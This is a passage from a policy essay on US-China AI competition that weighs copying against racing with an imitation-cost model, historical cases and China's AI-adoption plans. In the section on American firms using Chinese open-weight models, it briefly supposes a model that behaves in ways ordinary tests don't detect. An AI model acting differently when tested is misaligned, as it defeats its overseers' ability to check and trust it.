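Microsoft can also tolerate a lag more easily than most followers could. Its assistant, Copilot, can use ChatGPT or Claude as well as Microsoft's own models, so a customer with a hard problem need not wait three months for Microsoft to catch up. Microsoft already has Windows, Office and a vast number of business customers. These are complementary assets, the things a company needs to profit from an invention. If several companies offer nearly identical models, those customers are worth more than a small technical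 lead.

*The case for coming second* (Neely, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2026 that AI is "not an industry where your initial success means anything". Microsoft learned this with Copilot, which was early but was overtaken by ChatGPT, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Neely, a consultant, notes that Nadella's doubts about the frontier companies suit Microsoft's interests.

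### Depending on the leader

Neely's main objection is that a follower can wait too long. If one developer pulls decisively ahead, companies that build on other people's models will have to negotiate with it from a weak position. Microsoft has a contract to fall back on until 2032, but China does not, and an American government that believed it had a decisive lead might refuse to sell to it at any price.

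Followers can also damage the leader they depend on. Every customer who chooses a cheap copy leaves the leader with less money for the next discovery, and at some point its investors may stop funding it. In the extreme, each side gains by waiting for the other to go first. Microsoft avoided the problem by funding OpenAI. Chinese developers depend on American investors staying optimistic while Chinese models compete for the same customers. For now this danger is mostly theoretical. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, even though cheap Chinese models were already on the market.

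A leader that goes silent is a more serious threat to this strategy. In Gwern's story, China's crash programme begins because America shows off its AGI, so an American government that wanted to avoid provoking such a programme might say nothing. Companies find silence difficult because they need sales to pay for compute, and this is the best reason to think that followers will keep learning what works. A state-funded project would not need customers, so the Manhattan Project that the USCC wanted could hurt a follower more than the present competition between companies does, if America could keep it secret.

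A leader may be able to hide how far ahead it is without keeping all its work secret, because it can sell an older model while its researchers use a better one to design the next. A follower that looked only at public models could think it was three months behind when it was really a year behind, and might discover the difference only when the leader released something it could not match. The follower could count the leader's data centres and estimate their electricity use, but this would indicate only the scale of the leader's effort, not its results.

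Even a follower that sees everything the leader does needs researchers who already understand most of it and enough chips to repeat it. Suleyman's team could move quickly because Microsoft had plenty of both. Chinese companies together own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the first AGI took more compute than China could assemble, Chinese researchers might know exactly what to build and still have to wait years for the hardware. A state that intends to follow must therefore pay for good researchers and a large supply of chips before it knows what it will be copying. The plans Hsu described are meant to do that, and they cost far more than simply letting the Americans go first.

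## When copying beats inventing: a model with numbers

A company that waits and copies a product can spend less than the inventor, but it gives up the profits the inventor earns by having the market to itself until the copy appears. Those profits can easily be worth more than the saving. Economists have calculated when waiting pays for two companies and one product. Their model is much too simple for a contest between states, but it shows roughly how cheap copying has to be and why people who agree about that cost can still disagree about strategy.

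### Races and waiting games

Suppose two supermarket chains want the only good site in a small town. Each gains by buying before the other, so they are in a pre-emption race. Now suppose two oil companies own neighbouring plots and neither knows whether there is any oil. The company that drills first pays for the well, but both learn from it, so each would rather let the other go first, which makes this a waiting game. *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games* (Dasgupta, 1988) compares the two. New technology can produce either one, depending partly on how cheap it is to copy.

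If leading is worth more than following, each firm has a reason to adopt a new technology slightly before its rival plans to. Adopting early costs money because the market is still small, and the firms tend to keep moving their dates forward until that cost makes leading worth no more than following. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that this happens with two firms but need not happen with more. They also found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can instead wait and adopt together, late, with neither having a reason to move sooner.

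### Two identical firms

*Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) models both kinds of contest together. Two identical firms can each bring out a version of a new product. The first to do so pays I. The other can copy it at any later date for K, and the imitation cost is K as a share of I. A firm selling alone earns a profit of M, and when both sell, each earns D. Both profits grow with the market. M has to be more than twice D, which is usually true because competition pushes prices down. The market starts out too small to be worth entering, and each firm decides how large the market must be before it enters.

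In an example with round numbers, inventing costs $90 million, M is three times D, the market grows steadily by 5 per cent a year, and both firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. A firm with no fear of copying would wait past the point where it could break even, until a year's profit as sole seller reached $9 million, because delaying the $90 million cost by a year saves about $9 million in interest.

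The copier applies the same reasoning to its own, smaller cost. If copying costs $50 million, it waits until its share of a divided market would bring in $5 million a year, about ten years after the invention. A cheaper copy would appear sooner. The table gives each firm's total gain after costs, valued on the day of the invention.

| Cost of copying | Inventor's years alone | Inventor's gain | Copier's gain |
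|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 14 | $30 million | $15 million |
| $50 million | 10 | $18 million | $18 million |
| $40 million | 6 | nothing | $22.5 million |

When copying costs $60 million, a third less than inventing, both firms would still rather invent, because fourteen years without competition are worth more than the $30 million saved by copying. They therefore race, which brings the invention forward by about seven years and cuts the inventor's gain from $30 million to $15 million, the same as the copier's. When copying costs $40 million, both would rather copy. Their preference changes at $50 million, or 56 per cent of the cost of inventing.

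### The break-even cost

Two numbers determine the break-even point in general. One is m, which is M divided by D, or how much more a firm earns alone than when it shares the market. The other, b, is a number above 1 that describes the market's growth. When growth is steady, b is the discount rate divided by the growth rate, so it is 2 in the example. It falls as demand grows faster or becomes more uncertain. Setting the inventor's best possible gain equal to the copier's gives

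K/I = (b·m − b + 1)^(1/(b−1)) × m^(−b/(b−1))

Below this cost both firms prefer to be second, and above it both race. When b is 2, the formula reduces to (2m − 1)/m², which for m = 3 is five ninths, the 56 per cent of the example. Other values look like this:

| How much more a sole seller earns (m) | Fast or uncertain growth (b = 1.2) | b = 2 | Slow, steady growth (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 70% | 64% | 54% |
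| 3 times | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| 5 times | 42% | 36% | 29% |
| 10 times | 23% | 19% | 15% |

When sole possession is worth more, copying must be cheaper for waiting to pay. Growth has a smaller effect. A firm that expects fast or erratic growth already has more reason to delay spending, so it gives up less by letting its rival go first. With m = 3, lowering b from 2 to 1.2 raises the break-even cost only from 56 to 62 per cent, and it stays below 65 per cent however close b comes to 1.

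Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to wait is about m, so the two camps could agree on what copying costs and still choose opposite strategies. In the weak version of the case for racing, having AI alone might be worth three or five times as much as sharing it. A country that could copy for a third of the cost of inventing should then wait, or at least seriously consider it. In the strong version, m might be 100. Waiting would then be the better strategy only if copying cost less than 2 per cent of inventing, which no follower can count on.

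The actual cost of copying an AI model is disputed. If a follower had to pay only for final training runs, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent, waiting would beat racing everywhere in the table. If copying cost two thirds of what the leader spent, waiting would beat racing only in the top left corner.

### If both sides wait

The bottom row of the first table assumes that somebody invents the product at the usual time, but in the model neither firm would, because the inventor gains nothing by doing so. Each firm knows that its rival will copy quickly, so it waits until half the market would be enough to justify spending $90 million. The market has to triple first, which takes 22 years at 5 per cent growth. Even then, each firm hopes the other will invent first, and both wait for a further, random length of time.

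This waiting cancels the copier's advantage. Each firm's expected gain, measured from the date when a lone firm would have invented the product, is now $10 million, compared with $18 million when copying costs $50 million. Very cheap copying leaves both firms poorer, and customers wait decades for the product. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues show that the firms' combined profit is highest at the break-even cost, where neither has a reason to hurry or stall.

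In the example, the long delay is certain only if copying costs less than half as much as inventing. If copying costs between 50 and 56 per cent as much, one firm may invent the product roughly on time, or both may wait until the market has tripled.

The economist F. M. Scherer had described the same danger in words, with every company in an industry holding back its research for fear that quick imitators would wipe out the profits. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar reach a similar result in a different model, where firms can try out their own ideas or copy someone else's success. The chance to copy delays experiments, and patents reduce the delay.

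So one side's racing makes the other side's waiting profitable. A copier whose rival goes ahead on the original date gains $22.5 million, more than twice what it can expect if the rival also waits. The rival might go ahead because it overestimates its lead, or because it wants the invention for reasons other than profit. If American AI companies became as patient as their followers, those followers would have much less to copy.

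A company that keeps its weights secret and blocks distillation raises K, the cost of copying. That might lengthen its lead, as Anthropic hopes. But in the model, if K rose above the break-even point, the follower would no longer have a reason to accept second place. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues consider inventors that can spend money to make their products harder to copy. When the firms are already inclined to race, this spending intensifies the race and lowers both firms' profits, so they would do better to agree on a common standard beforehand.

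In the model, outcomes are better when the inventor sells its know-how to the copier. The fee makes inventing more attractive, and the copier doesn't have to repeat the work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's work is roughly this kind of arrangement, but one between the US and Chinese governments is hard to imagine.

### What imitation has cost

The best-known measurements of imitation cost are old and do not cover software. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the legal imitation of 48 new products. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. The figures cover everything needed to bring the copy to market: applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of production and marketing. If there was a patent, they include the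 cost of inventing around it.

An imitation cost of 65 per cent is higher than all but one of the break-even values in the second table. So for a typical product in this sample, the model predicts a race even though copying was about a third cheaper. This fits Mansfield's finding that firms routinely brought out new products knowing that others could imitate them for less. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years.

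The ratio varied a great deal from product to product, so the average can mislead. It depended partly on the share of the innovator's spending that went on research and on whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval. Firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but had at least doubled it for six. Outside the drug industry, firms would have introduced more than three quarters of the patented innovations without patent protection.

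These figures are also an imperfect test of the model because Mansfield could study only products that somebody had invented. A product never entered the sample if it was so easy to copy that every company waited for another to invent it. The average for all the products that companies might have developed could therefore be well below 65 per cent.

The model also assumes that a copier who pays K has a working product at once. Mansfield's imitators needed about 70 per cent of the innovator's time, and during that time the innovator could sell without competition. This delay makes inventing more attractive than the formula implies, so the true break-even cost is somewhat lower.

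### How pioneers fare

After the copier arrives, the model's two firms split the market equally for ever. The history of consumer products suggests that this overstates the pioneer's share. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 categories, and 17 of those pioneers failed, meaning that the brand disappeared from the category. On average, the pioneers ended up with 10 per cent of the market, and only four still led their categories.

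In earlier studies, pioneers held nearly 30 per cent of the market. Golder and Tellis attribute much of the difference to the data. The older studies used databases that left out defunct companies, and in one database 52 per cent of businesses described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis used books and articles published when each product was new. Chux was selling disposable nappies eleven years before Pampers, and MITS sold a personal computer six years before IBM did.

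Golder and Tellis then looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these companies had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. Only 8 per cent failed, and just over half still led. Golder and Tellis conclude that a company might do well to let others explore a market and then enter it with large resources.

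The 8 per cent failure rate is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems, because Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders for already winning and the pioneers only for being first. A fair comparison would include all the companies that entered second, third or tenth and never succeeded. Without them, a company thinking of following can infer very little about its own chances from that rate.

Researchers also disagree about who counts as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, because 3M was selling its Thermofax copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider the relevant market. Neither side is obviously wrong. Almost any successful company is the first in something if the market is defined narrowly enough, while a broad enough definition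 makes almost every pioneer a forgotten firm that failed.

Market share also differs from profit. A pioneer could earn well for some years, sell the business and still count as a failure. Lieberman and Montgomery cite work by Boulding and Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. But Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

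For AI, the most useful finding in Golder and Tellis may be that pioneers failed more often in durable goods, such as video recorders and computers (12 of 18), than in goods like soft drinks and detergent (five of 18). Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durable goods. A pioneer can also move before its suppliers are ready. Lieberman and Montgomery describe makers of chip-printing machines that moved first into a new generation and did badly because other companies had not yet solved the problems with the masks and coatings the machines needed.

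### What the model leaves out

The two firms in the model are identical, but America and China are not. If a country cannot afford I, it will copy even when the formula favours inventing. A small advantage can also have large effects. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues analyse two firms seeking a patent valuable enough to pay for one research programme but not two. The chance of success rises with experience, and the firm that started later can never have more experience than the leader. If both carry on, the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile whatever its rival does, and the follower will then have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if it is only a day behind.

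The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. A follower that might get a lucky early breakthrough, or catch up in secret before the leader can respond, has a reason to stay in the race. So its willingness to compete depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it has some hope of getting ahead. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), volunteers paired at random in simulated patent races made the most effort when tied and the least when behind.

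The model also has only one product, whereas chips and AI models come in generations. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which had little competition at the start of each generation of memory chips and spent the high profits it earned then on being first with the next. The formula leaves this out, so it understates the value of leading. Yet Bessen and Maskin point out that software, computers and semiconductors have been among the most innovative industries of recent decades despite weak patents and rapid imitation. One possible reason is that a company can later build on the improvements its imitators make.

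The formula assumes that the copier ends up level with the inventor, so it doesn't apply if a lead compounds. A country that copied an AI model while the leader was using that model to build a much better one would have paid K but would still not have D.

Governments also care about more than income. In the model, a firm that has not yet entered earns nothing, but its rival's success does it no harm. A government is worse off when only its rival has a tool like Mythos than when nobody has one. Waiting to copy therefore exposes a government to danger as well as lost profit, which makes it less attractive at any given imitation cost.

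The model also leaves out accidents. Its only penalty for moving early is that the market is still small. But a developer in a hurry may also test its systems less, and if a system does serious harm, the damage could reach the follower and countries that never entered the race.

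## The case for putting manufacturing first

In the two-firm model of copying, a company with a finished copy competes on equal terms with the inventor. In practice, the company also needs factories, sales staff and people who can repair what it sells, and a company that already has these may earn more from an invention than the inventor. The manufacturing-first strategy applies this reasoning to countries. If rivals can easily copy AI models, a government should spend on what they can't easily copy, such as power stations, robot makers and a workforce that knows how to use AI.

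### Who profits from an easily copied invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece tries to predict who will profit from an invention. Much depends on how easily others can copy it. Patents often do little to prevent copying, as Mansfield's figures suggested, and secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how it works.

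The rest depends on complementary assets, some of which are generic. A company with a new running shoe can use ordinary factory equipment, so no factory owner has much power over it. Other assets are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. They take time to build and lose most of their value if the invention fails. An inventor whose invention is hard to copy has time to build or rent them. If copying is easy and only a few companies own the specialised assets, those companies can demand most of the profit or make the copy themselves.

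Teece's main example is EMI, a British company that made records and electronics. One of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, invented the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into a cross-section of the body, and EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complicated than anything hospitals usually bought, so they needed training and maintenance. EMI was slow to see this need and could not meet it. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. EMI had left the business within about eight years of the scanner's American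 launch, and General Electric later bought what remained of it.

EMI was also unlucky. In 1977 American regulators began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. Even so, courts upheld some of EMI's patent claims and it kept receiving royalties. Teece thinks it could probably have succeeded with a partner such as Siemens, so an inventor may need only access to the right assets, not ownership.

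Teece applies the same argument to countries. The American company RCA did most of the development of colour television, but American manufacturers were not competitive at making the sets and missed most of the profit. He warned that the United States could not prosper for long by designing products and leaving Japan, Korea or Taiwan to make them. Nvidia has since become one of the world's most valuable companies by doing that. His theory can explain Nvidia's success, because its chips are hard to copy, but the example shows how much his warning depends on products being easy to copy.

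Who profits from AI also depends on which asset is scarce. If good models become almost free, the profit might go to the factories that use them or to the companies that rent out the computers that run them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the global market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese factories, by contrast, are plentiful and compete fiercely. CSIS reports that total profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by 33 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Customers got cheap cars and China got an industry that the rest of the world now depends on, but the owners of the complementary assets, the factories, did not get rich.

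### Ding's diffusion thesis

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, matters more for countries than invention does. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels between it and places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

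The thesis concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and are useful in most industries. Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanical skills spread widely among its engineers and tradesmen. Germany had the leading chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through American businesses. In each case Ding attributes the difference largely to education that produced many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Examples include night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the third.

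Germany and Japan were excellent manufacturers and still lost these contests, so Ding's thesis is a poor argument for putting manufacturing first. A government could follow his advice by teaching nurses and accountants to use AI.

Ding doesn't think China has the advantage, either. He titled a 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, and he concludes in his book that the United States is currently better placed to train the people who will spread AI. His work supports the case for China's priorities, but he doesn't predict that China will succeed.

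In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that its benefits take decades to arrive, which is longer than politicians plan for. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread technology well, because otherwise it is too easy to look at the winner and conclude that its institutions were the right ones.

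David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed because it had too few people to match the American economy. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. Japan's economy peaked at 71 per cent of America's, and China's is about 65 per cent. Ding's reply works better against Kang's point about Japan than against his point about China, which still has much more room to grow.

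### The Royal Navy waits, then builds

The nineteenth-century Royal Navy seems to have combined following with manufacturing. In the usual account, Britain let France introduce new kinds of warship, then used its larger industry to build more and better ones, until it reversed the policy with HMS Dreadnought in 1906.

Britain had good reason to wait because it had the largest fleet, and so lost most when a new design made existing ships obsolete. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of designing its warships, explained this in an 1858 memorandum quoted in James Phinney Baxter's *The Introduction of the Ironclad Warship* (1933). Walker thought that Britain should not introduce a costly new class of ship until a foreign power forced it to, but that it was then absolutely necessary to respond.

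Britain had already outbuilt France in steam battleships. France launched Napoléon, the first battleship designed around a screw propeller, in 1850. Over the next decade, France built 10 wooden steam battleships and converted 28 older ships, while Britain built 18 and converted 41.

In November 1859 France launched Gloire, the first ocean-going ironclad, which had a wooden hull covered in iron plates about 12 centimetres thick. Britain already knew about the French ship when it ordered Warrior six months earlier. Warrior entered service in 1861, about a year after Gloire, but it was more than 50% larger and slightly faster, and its whole hull was iron. France could build iron hulls too, but more slowly. It began the iron-hulled Couronne three months before Britain began Warrior, and finished it some months after Warrior was complete. France ordered many more ironclads in 1860, which worried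 the Admiralty for a year or two, but by the end of the decade Britain again had a clear lead.

Some historians doubt that waiting was a settled policy. The naval architect D. K. Brown, in *Before the Ironclad* (1990), describes an Admiralty that took new technology seriously and tested it early. It ordered iron frigates in the 1840s, but gave up on them as warships after firing trials showed that the iron of the time shattered dangerously. The navy was still testing armour plate in 1858, so part of the delay needs no strategic explanation. Britain also moved first when that suited it. HMS Devastation, launched in 1871, was the first ocean-going battleship without sails. Walker's memorandum proves that a senior official believed in waiting, but it doesn't prove that the navy followed that policy for half a century.

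Britain kept its lead in battleships after building Dreadnought, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four, and whose turbines made it faster than any of them. Critics complained that Britain had made its own huge fleet obsolete and given Germany a fresh start, but waiting would have preserved the old fleet's value for only a year or two. Congress had authorised two American battleships with a similar arrangement of guns in 1905, and Japan had already begun one, though it ran short of 12-inch guns and had to finish the ship with a mixture. Britain built Dreadnought in about fourteen months, and Germany's first equivalent entered service almost three years after it. When war came in 1914, Britain had about 20 such battleships and Germany about 14.

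Britain came out ahead both when it followed France in 1859 and when it led in 1906, so the case is better evidence for the value of shipyards than for the value of waiting. Britain's shipyards kept France's lead short, and no war broke out while that lead lasted. They also made starting again from nothing feasible in 1906.

China has more factories than any other country, much as Victorian Britain did. But building a frontier model takes a data centre full of advanced chips, which China is short of and America has in plenty. The comparison with Britain therefore suits China only for things that ordinary factories can build, such as robots and drones. Britain's main reason to wait was that a new invention would make its dominant fleet obsolete, and China has no equivalent lead to protect.

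### What China is doing

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be "application-oriented". He also spoke of China's complete industrial system, plentiful data and vast market, according to the official account in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025). The AI Plus plan followed in August. Its target of 70 per cent penetration by 2027 rises to 90 per cent by 2030 across the same six areas, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips. He said the government understands the importance of both but is putting more emphasis on adoption.

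Later documents are more specific. A manufacturing plan from January 2026 calls for three to five general-purpose industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan. It also calls for breakthroughs in fundamental AI theory, so Beijing has not given up on research. Whether it also seeks AGI is disputed, and American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on a single approach.

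Much of the money comes from cities and provinces that compete for AI companies. Many issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent if the chips are Chinese and 30 per cent if they are foreign. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for making a model open and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, which suggests that local officials see AI mainly as a tool for industry.

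Subsidies can also pay for capacity that goes unused. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the USCC (Luong, 2026), reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Data centres in those regions were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

The clearest results are in robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 factory robots at work in China in 2024, about five times as many as the 393,700 in the United States. Since China has about four times as many people, it has only about a quarter more robots per person. Most of these robots are industrial arms that repeat programmed movements, so they are better evidence of manufacturing strength than of AI use.

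Humanoid robots depend more on AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire's study of the Shenzhen company UBTECH. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan to bring the company into its car industry, and UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. That is fast, but the number of robots built is little evidence of how much useful work they do.

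Reported gains elsewhere are modest or hard to check. Luong cites a Guangdong factory where AI inspection cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved a little over 1 million yuan a year, about what Hangzhou pays for one open model. Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026) reports a court's claim that judges in Shenzhen handled 50 per cent more cases in 2025, partly because of an AI tool. Nobody outside the court can tell how much the tool contributed, or whether the judgments were as good as before.

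### Two loops

Luong's paper describes two loops through which all this might become a lasting advantage. In the first, Chinese companies publish open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the whole industry learns from the results. By early 2026, developers had published over 100,000 variations on Alibaba's Qwen models. In the second, factories and warehouses use cheap models and produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. Developers use the data to improve the models, and the factories then find more uses for them. Many of these models are small enough to run without the most advanced chips, so American export controls have little effect on this loop.

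The second loop works only if the data gets back to someone who trains models. A factory can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to Alibaba. Luong quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The government has responded with a national data registry and with accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset, but neither forces a carmaker to share its production data with a competitor's supplier.

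IBM's personal computer is a useful precedent for the open-weight loop. Teece describes how IBM published technical details of the machine in 1981, and by mid-1983 other companies were selling at least 3,000 products for it. The PC became the standard, but the same openness let rivals sell compatible computers. IBM lost its dominance, while Microsoft and Intel kept theirs because they supplied parts that every compatible computer needed. Alibaba could end up in IBM's position if everyone builds on Qwen but another company sells the computing, though this would matter less to Beijing if that company were Chinese.

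### Does China lead in diffusion?

China's plans describe what the government wants to happen, but many commentators write as if it already had. CSIS compared three surveys, one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, one by McKinsey and one by Microsoft, and found that they contradict each other.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
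| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even the SAS survey put American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology.

According to an official count reported by China Innovation Watch, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's percentage implies only about 150 million at almost the same time. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind the United States, where a survey found 54.6 per cent of working-age adults using generative AI, but the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners. If nearly all of the 602 million were of working age, the comparable Chinese figure would be about 60 per cent, slightly ahead of the American one.

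Use of open-weight models is especially hard to measure, as The Wire China notes, because people can download and adapt them without the developer knowing. Some American adoption also depends on Chinese models, so it is partly a success for both countries. The surveys count somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month as a user, and none of them measures whether AI makes whole industries more productive, which is the subject of Ding's thesis.

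Chinese companies may adopt AI slowly. In *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, Ngai and Leung (2026) describe a business software market only about a quarter the size of America's, because Chinese firms prefer to write their own tools. Large state-owned companies value headcount and resist automation. Wages are also lower, so a program that does an office worker's job saves less money in China than in America. An investor they quote says that China's problem with AI is demand, "not chips or models or supply". If he is right, subsidising more supply will not help much.

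In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns that rapid AI adoption could produce social unrest as well as growth. Chen and Rithmire make a related point about youth unemployment, and add that AI could worsen an old imbalance in which China makes more than its own people buy and has to export the rest.

On the evidence so far, China clearly leads in factory robots and free models, but nobody has shown that it leads in using AI across the economy.

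### American companies on Chinese models

The best evidence that China's models are spreading comes from the United States. The November 2026 report that compared Chinese open-weight models with Huawei equipment came from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Its main examples of US companies using these models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

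IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised Qwen model to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

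Both companies run the models on American servers, which reduces the risk to customers' data, as the committees acknowledge. Neither has paid the Chinese developers anything. Alibaba therefore gets no money or data from Airbnb, one of its best-known users, so Airbnb adds little to either of Luong's loops beyond publicity and perhaps some shared improvements.

The committees see a deliberate, state-backed Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and argue that Chinese developers have now begun to charge. Hangzhou's payments show that the state support is real, but companies also have their own reasons to offer free models, which attract users who may later pay for better ones. Chinese developers told the Asia Society in 2026 that the government had not pressed them to close their models, although its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also mentions reports that Beijing was considering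 export restrictions on the most advanced ones. A government set on making the world dependent would probably not consider such restrictions unless it thought the dependence was already secure.

The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how hard it would be for Airbnb to stop using Alibaba's model. Airbnb would have to test a different model and rewrite some software, whereas a phone company has to send crews to remove equipment from its masts. Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, though it could stop Alibaba from releasing the next one. The committees' worry that a model might behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect is more serious, because it applies from the first day of use. But giving models to American companies has done very little to capture profit so far.

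### Could better models build better factories?

People who want to race have a strong reply. If AI becomes as good as the best engineers, the country with the best models could use them to design better robots, production lines and power stations, and China's head start in manufacturing would shrink. The trained engineers Ding emphasizes would also matter less, because AI could do their work. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, drives its own diffusion.

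Faster growth can overcome a large head start if it lasts long enough. China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States. Suppose better AI models let America double its stock every year while China doubled its own every two years. America would catch up in a little under five years.

The difficulty is keeping China's growth slower for five years. Chinese companies have recently matched the best public models within months, which is less time than it takes to build a factory. If an American model designed a better production line, China would probably have an equivalent model before the line was built, and it has more production lines to improve. Even with a better design, American builders would need transformers, permits and skilled electricians, and they would still depend on Chinese magnets and batteries.

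The reply would be much stronger if a company kept a private model two years ahead of anything on sale and used it to design factories. But the company would still have to get them built, and China has the most experience of building factories quickly.

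## The case against racing, and what China is doing

Advocates of racing, following and building factories first disagree about how to compete, but they all take the competition as given, which critics of racing do not. Some critics say that China isn't trying to build AGI, so America is racing alone and may provoke China into racing too. Others say "race" is the wrong word because AI has no finish line. Still others accept that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that a race to build it would end in sabotage, war or loss of control over the system.

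If Xi Jinping ordered a crash programme, he would refute only one of these three arguments, the claim that America is racing alone. The other two are in tension, because if no country can win decisively, China has little reason to bomb an American data centre to stop America from winning.

### Is America racing alone?

When the USCC called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none. He wrote in Obsolete that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that America build it. He objected that the commission wanted a wartime effort without showing that China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

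Lovely compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, but the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military build-up. The Soviet Union then built more missiles, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental ones than the United States. Hawks can argue that the warning was early, while critics can argue that the American build-up helped cause the Soviet one.

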